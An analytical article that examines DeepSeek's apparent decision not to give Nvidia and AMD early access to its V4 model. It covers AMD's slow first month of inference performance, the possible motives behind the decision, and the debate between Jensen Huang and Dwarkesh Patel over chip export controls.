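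The slow code came mainly from PyTorch, which can run almost any model but lacks fast kernels for unusual operations. AMD's engineers used it as a fallback for V4's attention and other parts that had no dedicated kernels. Preparing the software for V4's expert layers alone took about 30 minutes each time, and SemiAnalysis had to extend its time limit to finish the test.

AMD's own inference engine, ATOM, was somewhat faster for a single user but could handle only one request at a time, because the early V4 version reserved cache space for a single text. AMD's dedicated kernel for the hyper-connections crashed, and its fast kernel for FP4 experts didn't work on the MI355X either, so ATOM also relied on slower substitutes.

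### AMD's catch-up

SemiAnalysis recorded 31 performance changes to SGLang's AMD version by 22 May, most of them by four engineers. The team replaced the PyTorch code with dedicated kernels, added support for FP4 experts and merged many small operations.

| Date | Format | Throughput per chip, 8 requests | Speed per user, 8 requests | Throughput per chip, 64 requests | Speed per user, 64 requests | Highest throughput per chip |
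|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | FP8 | 20.4 | 2.4 | 67.4 | 0.9 | 67.4 (64 requests) |
| 2 May | FP4 | 115.8 | 13.9 | 359.9 | 5.2 | 500.2 (128 requests) |
| 4 May | FP4 | 153.0 | 18.4 | 455.7 | 6.9 | 614.6 (128 requests) |
| 10 May | FP4 | 233.4 | 28.6 | 802.9 | 14.8 | 1,503.2 (256 requests) |
| 21 May | FP4 | 348.2 | 41.8 | 959.6 | 16.8 | 2,256.1 (256 requests) |

All speeds in the table are in tokens per second. AMD (2026) advertised an improvement of more than 100 times in less than a month, and SemiAnalysis put it at exactly 110.5 times. Both figures are misleading on their own because SemiAnalysis divided the throughput with 256 requests on 21 May by the throughput with only eight on 25 April, and throughput normally rises with the number of requests. The gain over the highest throughput on the first day was 33.5 times.

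At equal loads, the gain was smaller still. Throughput rose about 17 times with eight requests, 19 times with 32 and 14 times with 64. These are large improvements for four weeks of work on the same chips, though they partly reflect how low throughput was at the start.

Users benefited most from the first week's changes. By 2 May, with eight requests, each user received almost 14 tokens per second, fast enough to read along. Later changes made the service cheaper and let it serve more people at acceptable speeds.

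AMD's customers could get this speed only with a separate version of SGLang. Developers merged the first part of the work into the main branch on 18 May, but the most important optimisations were still missing four days later. SemiAnalysis expected the main branch to be about ten times slower until developers moved them over. Support for older chips also lagged. In June, the hosting company Doubleword was still documenting its own effort to run the smaller model on AMD's 2023 chip, in *Bringing Up DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD MI300X* (2026).

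Performance on AMD's MI355X continued to improve. Citing InferenceX results, Yihao Wang of the SGLang team told the cloud company DigitalOcean that V4-Pro had passed 3,500 tokens per second per chip on the MI350X and MI355X in June.

### The MI355X against the B200

Nvidia's software was also improving, and in late May the B200 still had about five times the MI355X's throughput when each user received 15 to 30 tokens per second. Both chips ran the FP4 model through SGLang on eight-chip servers.

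On paper, the AMD chip should have done at least as well on most measures:

| Specification per chip | MI355X | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory speed | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| FP8 operations per second | 5,033 trillion | 4,500 trillion |
| Link speed to other chips | 576 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

SemiAnalysis attributed the gap to software and expected AMD to close it within a couple of weeks. The difference in link speed may have mattered more than this suggests. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that a chip running V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to complete all communication between experts while it computes. The B200 has a ratio of 5.0, within the limit, but the MI355X has 8.7, so at full computing speed, with the experts spread over several chips, AMD's chip would sometimes have to wait for data. Chips rarely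 reach their full computing speed, so the effect in practice is uncertain, but it can't explain a fivefold gap.

AMD claimed in June that the MI355X already matched or exceeded the B200 and B300 across most of the range. It used ATOM for its own chip and vLLM for Nvidia's, and the results came from a submission that InferenceX had not yet accepted. Shan and colleagues noted that ATOM had no production customers at the time. AMD's figures may therefore fairly reflect what the hardware can do, but few customers could have expected that performance from the software they used.

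SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* made a more realistic comparison in August, using recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. Half of the inputs were longer than 88,000 tokens, and one in ten was longer than 272,000, while the median answer had 413 tokens. The model was the final version of V4-Pro, which has an added component that guesses upcoming tokens, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*.

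Until 21 August, AMD's MI355X with SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 with vLLM in performance per dollar, measured by the time to complete a request. The B200 with SGLang and the B300 with vLLM were already ahead of it. Inferact and Nvidia then improved vLLM, which put the B200 ahead with that engine too. The MI355X was most competitive when it served few users at high speed, and less so when many users shared each chip. Performance per dollar also depends on price, so two chips can match on this measure without being equally fast.

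### How much early access would have helped AMD

AMD's poor start is what one would expect if its engineers first saw V4 on release day. They made the model usable in about eight days, so even a week of early access might have prevented the worst problems. With the several weeks that Chinese chipmakers reportedly had, AMD might have launched at close to the speeds it reached in May. But its engineers would probably have progressed more slowly before the release, without the public code from others and the frequent InferenceX tests that they could use afterward.

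But Nvidia apparently had no direct access before release either, and its chips still ran V4 at launch. They worked because DeepSeek and the engine teams had already written fast kernels for Nvidia hardware. Apparently nobody with early access had done the same for AMD. If DeepSeek had trained its models on AMD chips, those chips might have run V4 well even if AMD had not seen the model before release. Withholding a model therefore hurts a chipmaker most when few outsiders write software for its chips.

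AMD's software also had problems unrelated to V4. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD's engineers had less than a tenth of the computing capacity that Nvidia's had for stable development and testing. One of AMD's FP4 mixture-of-experts kernels had sometimes produced fluent but wrong answers with DeepSeek's older R1 model, and AMD corrected it only in June. Engineers had been able to study R1 for well over a year, so a lack of early access can't explain that fault.

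Other launches allow a rough comparison. On 16 February, AMD (2026) announced first-day support for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 "in close collaboration" with its developers. On 28 April, four days after V4's release, AMD (2026) described itself as one of the first chipmakers with optimised support for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a large model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The MiMo launch is especially useful because AMD's software was at almost the same stage as at V4's release, and AMD used the same two engines, SGLang and ATOM. AMD could evidently have a model ready on time when the developer cooperated. The comparison is imperfect because AMD judged its own work and V4 had more unusual components that needed new kernels.

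AMD's launch of MiniMax M3 in June was less polished. AMD offered recipes for vLLM and SGLang but said more optimisation would follow. SemiAnalysis had to correct several faults, including one that prevented the model from predicting tokens ahead on AMD chips. With 32 requests, M3's throughput later rose about threefold, compared with 19-fold for V4-Pro. The two tests may have used texts of different lengths, but M3 clearly started much closer to what AMD's chips could do.

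Early access probably explains much of the difference between a slow launch and an unusable one. By August, AMD had had the public weights for almost four months, so early access explains little of the gap that remained. The number of engineers working on each chip and the quality of its existing software mattered more by then.

Nvidia's chips still had strong support when V4.1-Flash launched in September. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* gives results for Nvidia's H200 and GB300 but none for AMD. V4.1 has 189 gibibytes of large lookup tables, which the SGLang developers moved from the GB300's memory to the server's main memory. This left room for 36 percent more KV cache at about the same speed. They also sped up the reading of 8,000-token prompts by a factor of 1.56 on the H200 and 1.37 on the GB300 by skipping some calculations in the later layers for all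 but the last 128 tokens.

The developers thanked DeepSeek for the model but didn't mention a launch-day collaboration, though they had in April. It is unclear whether they or any American chipmaker had early access to V4.1. A customer who wanted to run the model on AMD chips on the first day had no published speeds, but the lack of results doesn't mean that the model failed on those chips.

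## Why DeepSeek may have done it

DeepSeek does not seem to have publicly explained why it kept V4 from Nvidia and AMD. Possible reasons include a shortage of American chips, pressure from the Chinese government, a wish to hide how it trained the model, the political risk of dealing with Nvidia, and a declining need for Nvidia's help. The closest thing to a company statement is the leaked transcript of founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors.

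### What Liang told investors

The Chinese financial site Gelonghui hosts the transcript, with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The transcript spread online in late July, but the meeting probably took place in May or June, because Liang refers to a release at the end of April and expects the next one at the end of June.

The leaked transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's remarks is probably genuine. DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after the remarks spread, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026). *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) also treats the transcript as a record of his views. Some passages are garbled, and Liang had a reason to persuade investors that DeepSeek could get enough chips. But he thought he was speaking privately, and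 the moderator asked the audience not to repeat sensitive details such as the number of chips.

Nobody at the meeting asked about early access, and Liang didn't mention AMD. He said DeepSeek bought Huawei's Ascend 950 processors to help Huawei build its ecosystem, meaning the software and tools that make a chip easy to use. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 of them, roughly a tenth of what he thought the big Chinese internet companies were getting. He said those companies needed the chips more, because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" ones. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article on the leak, also gives building the ecosystem as the main reason for DeepSeek's spending on Huawei.

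Liang called the ecosystem a matter of confidence. He expected people to accept within a year that software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem, leaving Huawei's limited production as the only one. Giving Huawei early access to V4 fits this aim, because a famous model that runs well on Ascend from the day of its release is good publicity for the chip.

But DeepSeek could have helped Huawei without excluding anyone. Liang also told investors that he wanted other companies to run DeepSeek's models, and worried only that they would get details wrong or pay too much. AMD's customers had this kind of trouble in V4's first week. His remarks therefore explain Huawei's early access much better than AMD's lack of it.

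### A shortage of American chips

DeepSeek may have put Huawei first because it expected to depend on Huawei's chips. Liang said that Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, but that everyone had to turn to them when Nvidia's weren't available. DeepSeek also promised a cheaper V4-Pro once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived.

In February 2026, the legal supply of strong American chips to China was small and uncertain. Nvidia was licensed to ship only a small number of H200s there, under strict inspection rules, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*. Nvidia was also leaving Chinese data-centre revenue out of its sales forecast. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, but that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. DeepSeek must have had much less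 while preparing V4.

DeepSeek went on to serve customers with Huawei's Ascend chips, as would be expected if it was preparing to depend on Huawei. Cunningham concluded that 16,000 of these chips could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's inference demand in mid-2026 and much of its post-training, the work that refines a model after the main training run.

Liang, however, considered the Huawei order too small to matter much. Almost all the machines DeepSeek expected in the following months were Nvidia's. He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, so DeepSeek's allotment was 8 percent of the Ascends it would need. His view and Cunningham's are compatible, because serving today's models takes far fewer chips than training a much larger one.

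Huawei could hardly have supplied many more chips. The research group Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few chips available, DeepSeek had good reason to get as much work as possible out of each one, and early software tuning helps with that.

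A shortage still doesn't explain why DeepSeek left AMD unprepared. Huawei may have asked for exclusive access in return for scarce chips, but there seems to be no report of such a condition. DeepSeek may also have had too few engineers to support more chipmakers while V4 was running late. Liang said he was willing to help anyone, even competitors, but that finding the time and staff was a separate problem. A lack of engineers is a plausible explanation but an incomplete one, because sending AMD the weights would have taken little work, and DeepSeek apparently found time for the vLLM and SGLang teams.

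### Pressure from the Chinese government

Ben Bajarin, the analyst in the original Reuters article, thought the decision was probably part of a broader Chinese government strategy "to try to keep US hardware and models disadvantaged" in China, as quoted in The Standard. The article gives no evidence of official involvement.

China's government favoured domestic chips. In 2025 it urged DeepSeek to train on Ascend and discouraged purchases of foreign chips. By April 2026, it was blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Huawei's business, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’*. Nvidia's finance chief said the company had recorded no revenue from H200 sales in China, even though the US government had begun to allow them.

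These measures concern which chips companies buy and use. No known Chinese rule or instruction covers which chipmakers may see a model before release. Other Chinese developers also kept working with American chipmakers, which a general ban would have prevented. AMD announced first-day support for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 nine days before the Reuters report, and Moonshot worked with both Nvidia and AMD on Kimi K3 in July. Officials could have made a special request to DeepSeek because of its fame, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

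DeepSeek also didn't follow the government's preferences closely when it bought chips. Liang planned to spend investors' money on as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price, and he spoke mainly of Nvidia's. ChinaTalk argues that he doesn't want DeepSeek to be an "out-and-proud part of China, Inc." but sees value in aligning with Beijing on technological independence. DeepSeek may therefore have withheld V4 because it thought officials would like that, without waiting for an order, though this would be very hard to prove or disprove.

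Withholding V4 was also a poor way to weaken American hardware in China. When DeepSeek released V4, it published fast attention kernels for Nvidia's Hopper chips. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so Chinese companies that already owned H20s could use the kernels.

### The allegation about Blackwell chips

In the Reuters article on the withholding, a senior Trump administration official also alleged that DeepSeek had trained its latest model, presumably V4, on a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in mainland China, an apparent violation of US export controls. The official said that DeepSeek might remove technical signs that it had used American chips, and that it planned to claim publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's.

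A cover-up would suggest a motive for withholding V4, since Nvidia's engineers would be well placed to recognise a model trained on the company's chips. But in Reuters' account, the official didn't connect the alleged cover-up with the decision about early access.

The motive is weak because DeepSeek was going to publish the model anyway, so withholding it could only delay an examination by some weeks. DeepSeek might have wanted the time to remove traces of Blackwell. If so, it apparently failed, because Unemployment Labs later found signs of Blackwell in the published weights.

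DeepSeek has also been fairly open about its work on Blackwell. Its published attention kernels support these chips, and so does its inference engine, as TechNode notes. One of its published tests ran on 64 B200s, so DeepSeek or a partner must have had access to at least that many.

The published kernels are good evidence that DeepSeek wasn't hiding all contact with Blackwell, but they don't settle where it trained V4. The official's more specific allegation could still be true, because DeepSeek could have written the kernels on machines rented outside China, and been open about that, while hiding a training cluster inside the country.

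DeepSeek also doesn't seem to have falsely claimed that it trained V4 on Huawei's chips, as the official expected. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of V4's training, but Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage. Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. In September, Liang still described training on domestic chips as a goal. He told investors it was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He would hardly have said this if he wanted people to believe that DeepSeek had already trained V4 on them.

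### What followed from the allegation

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. As of early December 2026, the US government appears not to have announced any charge or penalty against the company over Blackwell chips. Several later reports made the allegation more plausible but did not confirm it.

In June, US officials worried that Chinese companies had used a gap in the export rules to acquire Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. The government issued new guidance to close the gap, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company could therefore have obtained Blackwell chips without smuggling them, although this wouldn't by itself explain a cluster in mainland China.

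Liang's remark about "noncompliant" chips became public in July. He didn't say which chips he meant or whose rules they broke. Both the American and Chinese governments restricted purchases. He also said B200s would be worth buying in any quantity, but he didn't say DeepSeek owned any.

In November, three people told The Information that companies tied to the businesswoman Alice Huang had recently invested in DeepSeek (*Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*). Huang is chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation in the United States. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed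 and doesn't mention DeepSeek. The investments came too late to explain how DeepSeek trained V4.

The lack of a penalty is weak evidence that DeepSeek did nothing wrong. In December, insiders alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling. One source said that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. A few weeks earlier, the two departments had called their record extremely strong, citing 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

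DeepSeek has very probably used Blackwell chips in some way, but no one has proven that it trained V4 on them in mainland China. Even if it did, a wish to hide this is one of the weaker explanations for withholding the model from Nvidia and AMD.

### The political cost of working with Nvidia

By February 2026, open cooperation carried risks for both DeepSeek and Nvidia. Four weeks before the Reuters report, a congressional letter had criticised Nvidia for helping DeepSeek. The American AI company Anthropic had recently accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to copy its Claude model's abilities. A visible partnership with Nvidia would also have been awkward for DeepSeek in China, where officials wanted companies to rely less on American chips.

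Nobody involved seems to have given this as the reason, so the evidence for it is mostly timing. The timing doesn't match especially closely, because Chinese chipmakers may already have had V4 when the letter appeared.

US officials had privately considered a much harsher step, adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist called the Entity List. An interagency committee approved the additions in 2025, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026). American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the list. A listing wouldn't necessarily stop Nvidia from receiving a DeepSeek model, but it could stop Nvidia's engineers from sending technical help in return.

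Collins (2026) writes in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the stated concern behind the proposed listing was DeepSeek's alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. The committee had approved the listing before the Blackwell allegation became public, so the proposal wasn't a response to it.

The Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. One of Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025, according to 凤凰网科技. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, noted that the government had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

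When asked about the plan, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau said only that it regularly used the Entity List and other tools. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian urged the United States to stop politicising trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek does not seem to have been added to the list since.

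There is no sign that DeepSeek or Nvidia knew of the committee's decision in February. The threat became more visible in April, when US lawmakers and experts called on the government to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These calls came too late to influence the original decision to withhold V4, but they could have discouraged DeepSeek from reversing it before the release.

If the two companies wanted to avoid direct contact, they could have left the work of supporting Nvidia's chips to the inference-engine teams, which is largely what happened. But Nvidia hosted and promoted V4 itself, so it wasn't trying to hide its interest in DeepSeek's models. Political risk is also a weaker explanation for AMD's exclusion, because the congressional letter was about Nvidia.

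### Less need for Nvidia's help

Liang told investors that Nvidia's software advantage was disappearing fast. AI can now write much of the code that a new chip needs, and engineers can rewrite kernels quickly in TileLang. He also expected future AI chips, including Nvidia's own, to move away from the graphics-card design that CUDA grew out of. When an investor asked whether TileLang made the hardware less efficient, Liang replied that a loss of 1 to 2 percent was acceptable.

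According to the transcript, Liang also claimed that DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's chips with TileLang and almost none of Nvidia's software. The TileLang kernels that DeepSeek published alongside V3.2-Exp came out nine months after V3, so he may have been simplifying, or the transcript may have the wrong version number.

V4's launch on Nvidia's chips supports his general point. DeepSeek could leave Nvidia out without making the model unusable for most customers outside China.

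DeepSeek could manage without Nvidia's help because it had its own fast CUDA kernels for V4, but a company doesn't usually end a useful partnership just because it can manage alone. DeepSeek also had its own fast CUDA kernels for V3.2-Exp, and Nvidia's engineers still helped prepare that launch. The explanation doesn't work for AMD, whose chips had no fast kernels for V4 at launch.

### How the explanations fit together

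Most of these explanations are compatible. DeepSeek could have wanted a second source of chips, known that the government would approve, and worried about the politics of working with Nvidia. Because it is skilled at writing kernels, it would have lost little by withholding the model. It could also have had a secret Blackwell cluster without that affecting its choice of partners.

The explanations differ more over whether DeepSeek deliberately excluded the American companies. Reuters' sources said DeepSeek "did not provide access", which could mean that it refused a request or that it never offered. If its engineers spent the last months before release on Huawei's chips and didn't get round to anyone else's, "withheld" is too strong. It isn't publicly known whether Nvidia or AMD asked for the model.

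AMD is the best test of any explanation, because it had been DeepSeek's named partner on V3 and was much less able to manage without help. Government pressure or an exclusive deal with Huawei would account for its exclusion directly. So would neglect, if DeepSeek runs few or no AMD chips itself. The following evidence would help to decide between the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would strengthen it |
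|---|---|
| Shortage of American chips | An agreement that gave Huawei exclusive early access in return for chips |
| Government pressure | An official instruction to DeepSeek, or similar exclusions by other Chinese developers |
| Hiding the use of Blackwell | Records showing that DeepSeek removed signs of Blackwell from V4 before release |
| Political cost | Messages in which DeepSeek or Nvidia cited the congressional letter as a reason to avoid contact |
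| Less need for Nvidia's help | Proof that DeepSeek did share V4 with AMD, contrary to the Reuters report |

The most likely motive, on current evidence, is that DeepSeek wanted to make Huawei's chips a practical alternative to Nvidia's. This is the only motive Liang himself is known to have described, and DeepSeek kept investing in Ascend software long after V4's release. DeepSeek also had less to lose by neglecting Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips would run the model anyway. AMD's exclusion is harder to explain, and neglect seems at least as likely as a deliberate policy.

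## Why the decision was seen as important

AMD's customers had a poor first month with V4, but most commentators were more concerned that popular Chinese models might come to run best on Chinese chips, and that buyers in other countries would then choose chips to suit the models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 15 April 2026, nine days before V4's release.

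### Huang's argument

Patel asked whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. Huang thought they should, and said that the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He was talking about which chips a model runs on, not which companies see it before release, but giving Huawei early access is an obvious way to get DeepSeek's models running on its chips first.

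His argument has four steps:

1. Developers tune their models to the chips they work with, so the models run best on those chips.
2. Chinese developers publish their models openly, and the tuning travels with the models to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.
3. Buyers there choose the chips on which popular models run best without extra work.
4. American chipmakers lose ground, while Chinese chipmakers gain the sales and the developers they need to improve.

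Huang's main evidence was Nvidia's success. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and they build on Nvidia's software. He compared this with the x86 and Arm processor designs, which have lasted for decades because replacing them takes so much time and money. Patel answered that Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones had sold very well in China without locking anyone in, and that Chinese rivals now dominate both markets. Huang said people can easily change their brand of car but not their computing platform.

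The Next Web made Huang's warning sound broader than it was by quoting him as if he had said that China would become superior to the United States. In the transcript, he was speaking only of China's "tech stack", meaning its chips and the software written for them.

V4's launch did not quite match his warning, because the model ran on Nvidia's chips on the first day rather than coming out on Huawei's first. But it reached usable speeds on Huawei's chips before it did on AMD's.

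### How hard it is to move a model

Patel doubted that tuning ties a model to one company's chips. He said that American developers already use several kinds, and that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work and that models don't run better afterwards. He said "I am the evidence" when Patel asked for evidence of large differences.

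The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thought Huang had not answered the point about Anthropic, whose models work well on all three kinds of chip. He accepted that a model loses some efficiency when it is moved to a different kind of chip, but thought the loss was usually moderate. He also expected AI to do more of the conversion work. Ben Bajarin, the analyst in the original Reuters article, had already said that AI coding tools were cutting the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks".

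AMD's progress with V4 after release fits this estimate, although its chip was still well behind Nvidia's B200 in late May. Huang was therefore right that a model can run much worse on an unfamiliar chip for some time, but V4 gives little reason to think the disadvantage is permanent.

Anthropic is also a special case because it has its own specialists and only its own models to support. A bank in Nairobi that wants to run DeepSeek's model probably has neither the staff nor the time to rewrite kernels. Huang had such buyers in mind when he talked about how models run "out of the box". But the bank doesn't have to do this work itself, because V4 is an open model and every AMD customer can use fast kernels for it once AMD's engineers publish them.

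Engineers can rewrite kernels later, but they can't so easily change choices the developer makes before training, such as the size of the experts and how much data they exchange. Huang seemed to mean something like this when he said that AI is "more than kernel optimization". Patel suggested that engineers could use distillation, training a second model that suits their own chips to imitate the original.

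V4's design doesn't seem to favour Huawei in this way. Its experts use a four-bit format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips handle directly, while Huawei's older 910C has no native support even for FP8. A model that DeepSeek designed and trained entirely on Ascend might be different.

### Who runs DeepSeek's models

By February 2026, users had downloaded DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face more than 75 million times, according to Reuters. Among models released in the previous year, Chinese ones had more downloads than those from any other country.

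Bajarin nevertheless expected a minimal effect on Nvidia and AMD, because most businesses don't run DeepSeek's models. He said DeepSeek "serves as a benchmarking model more than anything else". He gave no figures in the article, but his view is compatible with the download numbers, because they don't show how many businesses use the models. The count includes students who try a model once and delete it, and repeat downloads by companies that fetch the same files for each new server. It leaves out businesses that use DeepSeek through a cloud service.

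Bajarin was estimating how much one decision would affect data-centre chip sales, while Huang was predicting what would happen over several years if Chinese models kept spreading. Low business use in early 2026 is evidence against an immediate effect but is weaker evidence about the long term.

Open publication also makes a model easier to move between chips. Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can run an open model on any accelerator, and asked why that would stop being true. Huang answered, "Suppose it's optimized for Huawei." That answer describes the danger but doesn't explain why engineers elsewhere couldn't optimise the model again for other chips. DeepSeek made that easier by publishing fast kernels for Nvidia's chips along with V4.

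Mowshowitz noticed that Huang had generalized from one Chinese model to "all of the AI models". The most capable models would probably still be American, and nobody would have tuned those for Huawei. Huang's conclusion follows only if buyers care more about open Chinese models than about the best American ones. Some might, because open models are cheap and a company can run them on its own machines.

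### What buyers would choose

Even a model perfectly tuned to a weaker chip may not make up for the chip's limits. Patel said that China was still making chips with a 7-nanometre process because export controls kept it from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Nvidia was moving to 3 nanometres and would later reach 1.6. Smaller numbers indicate newer processes, which generally fit more transistors on a chip. To win customers abroad, Chinese chips would need models matched to them so well that buyers chose them over American chips several generations ahead.

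Huang thought this gave too much weight to manufacturing. He said that transistors had improved by about 75 percent between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, while Blackwell was 50 times better overall. He attributed most of the gain to chip design, networking and software, and so thought a company with older factories could still compete. Mowshowitz understood the factor of 50 as the gain in energy efficiency on the same task, including better software, rather than a chip-to-chip comparison.

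A model can also use a weak chip well and still run faster on a strong one. As Mowshowitz pointed out, a model that runs most efficiently on foreign hardware doesn't necessarily run best on it. In DeepSeek's charts for V4.1-Flash, the software used a larger share of the Ascend 950DT's capacity than of the B200's, but the B200 still processed prompts almost three times as fast.

A low enough price could lead buyers to choose Huawei's 950DT over Nvidia's B200. When each user received answers at the same speed, the 950DT produced roughly a third as much text as the B200. If a B200 cost a hypothetical $30,000 to buy and run, a 950DT would have to cost less than about $10,000 to produce text more cheaply. Huawei could offer such a price, perhaps with government support, and some buyers can't get Nvidia's chips at all. Such buyers would choose Ascend for its price or availability, and tuning would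 only reduce the performance they gave up.

### Whether Nvidia would lose sales

Mowshowitz's most practical objection was that Nvidia and Huawei can already sell every chip they make, so a chip Nvidia sells in China is one it doesn't sell elsewhere. As long as the shortage lasts, losing some customers to Huawei does Nvidia very little harm.

Huang argued that if Nvidia gives up the world's second-largest computing market, Chinese chipmakers can use it to grow and attract developers, and later compete everywhere. He said that American policy had already pushed the US telecommunications industry out of most of the world in a similar way. Mowshowitz didn't think the two cases were alike.

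Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, but also that China would make the same progress without them. Huang replied that people use what they have when they can't get something better. This partly resolves the contradiction, since Chinese companies could manage with Huawei's chips and still prefer Nvidia's. But if Nvidia's chips are better, selling them helps Chinese developers build better models, which is what Patel wanted him to admit. Huang eventually accepted that sales would give China more computing power and asked, "So what?"

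Huang also exaggerated Huawei's output, or counted it unusually. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang said "millions". The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* also judged that Huang stretched the truth most when he discussed Chinese manufacturing capacity.

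Nvidia has a large commercial interest in the argument. Huang has valued the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion, and he told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of it before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). ChinaTalk concluded that Nvidia and AMD are the only American AI companies that benefit commercially from selling such chips to China. American companies that build models and applications would face better-equipped competitors.

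The interest was clearest when Huang said that a capable model that runs best on American chips was good news, even if its developer was Chinese. Mowshowitz took this as proof that Huang cared only about chip sales. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, so he wasn't arguing for his own profit. In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, Kantrowitz (2026) also wrote that Huang's answers on China "fell flat".

Huang has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make him wrong, and few people know more about how software keeps customers loyal to a chip. Still, he offered little evidence beyond his word on the central point, how strongly tuning ties buyers to one company's chips.

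### The argument over export controls

Opponents of the controls treated DeepSeek's work with Huawei as a sign that the policy was creating a rival. Huang said that forcing Nvidia out had "accelerated their chip industry" and made Chinese developers concentrate on Chinese designs. The Next Web similarly argued that Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia's CUDA software had given the United States leverage beyond the chips themselves, and that DeepSeek's move to Huawei's CANN software weakened it. The article overstated the effect when it said the move "breaks that dependency", since DeepSeek released CUDA kernels with V4 and kept improving its software for Nvidia's chips afterwards.

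Supporters of the controls saw the decision as evidence that they were working. Patel, the podcaster, cited estimates that China can produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States has, and said that DeepSeek's founder had named computing power as the company's bottleneck. Shan and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis later wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". DeepSeek's warning at launch that a lack of high-end chips would limit V4-Pro fits this view. DeepSeek would also have had less reason to spend months on Huawei's chips if it had plenty of Nvidia's.

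Dwarkesh Patel worried that China might be first to develop a model with dangerous abilities. His example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic had first given it to selected companies so that they could repair their software. He argued that with more chips, a Chinese developer might have built such a model earlier and could have run a million copies instead of a thousand. Huang answered that China already had enough computing power for this, because it could make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. He preferred talks between researchers in the two countries about what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk called this naive, because an earlier understanding about hacking between the American and Chinese presidents had lasted perhaps three months.

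The two readings of DeepSeek's decision can both be true. The controls made Nvidia's chips scarce, which pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei, but Huawei still couldn't supply enough. People who accept all of this can disagree about the policy because they care about different periods. Patel was most worried about the next few years, when a lead in computing power might decide who gets dangerous abilities first. Huang was more worried about who would sell the world's chips after that.

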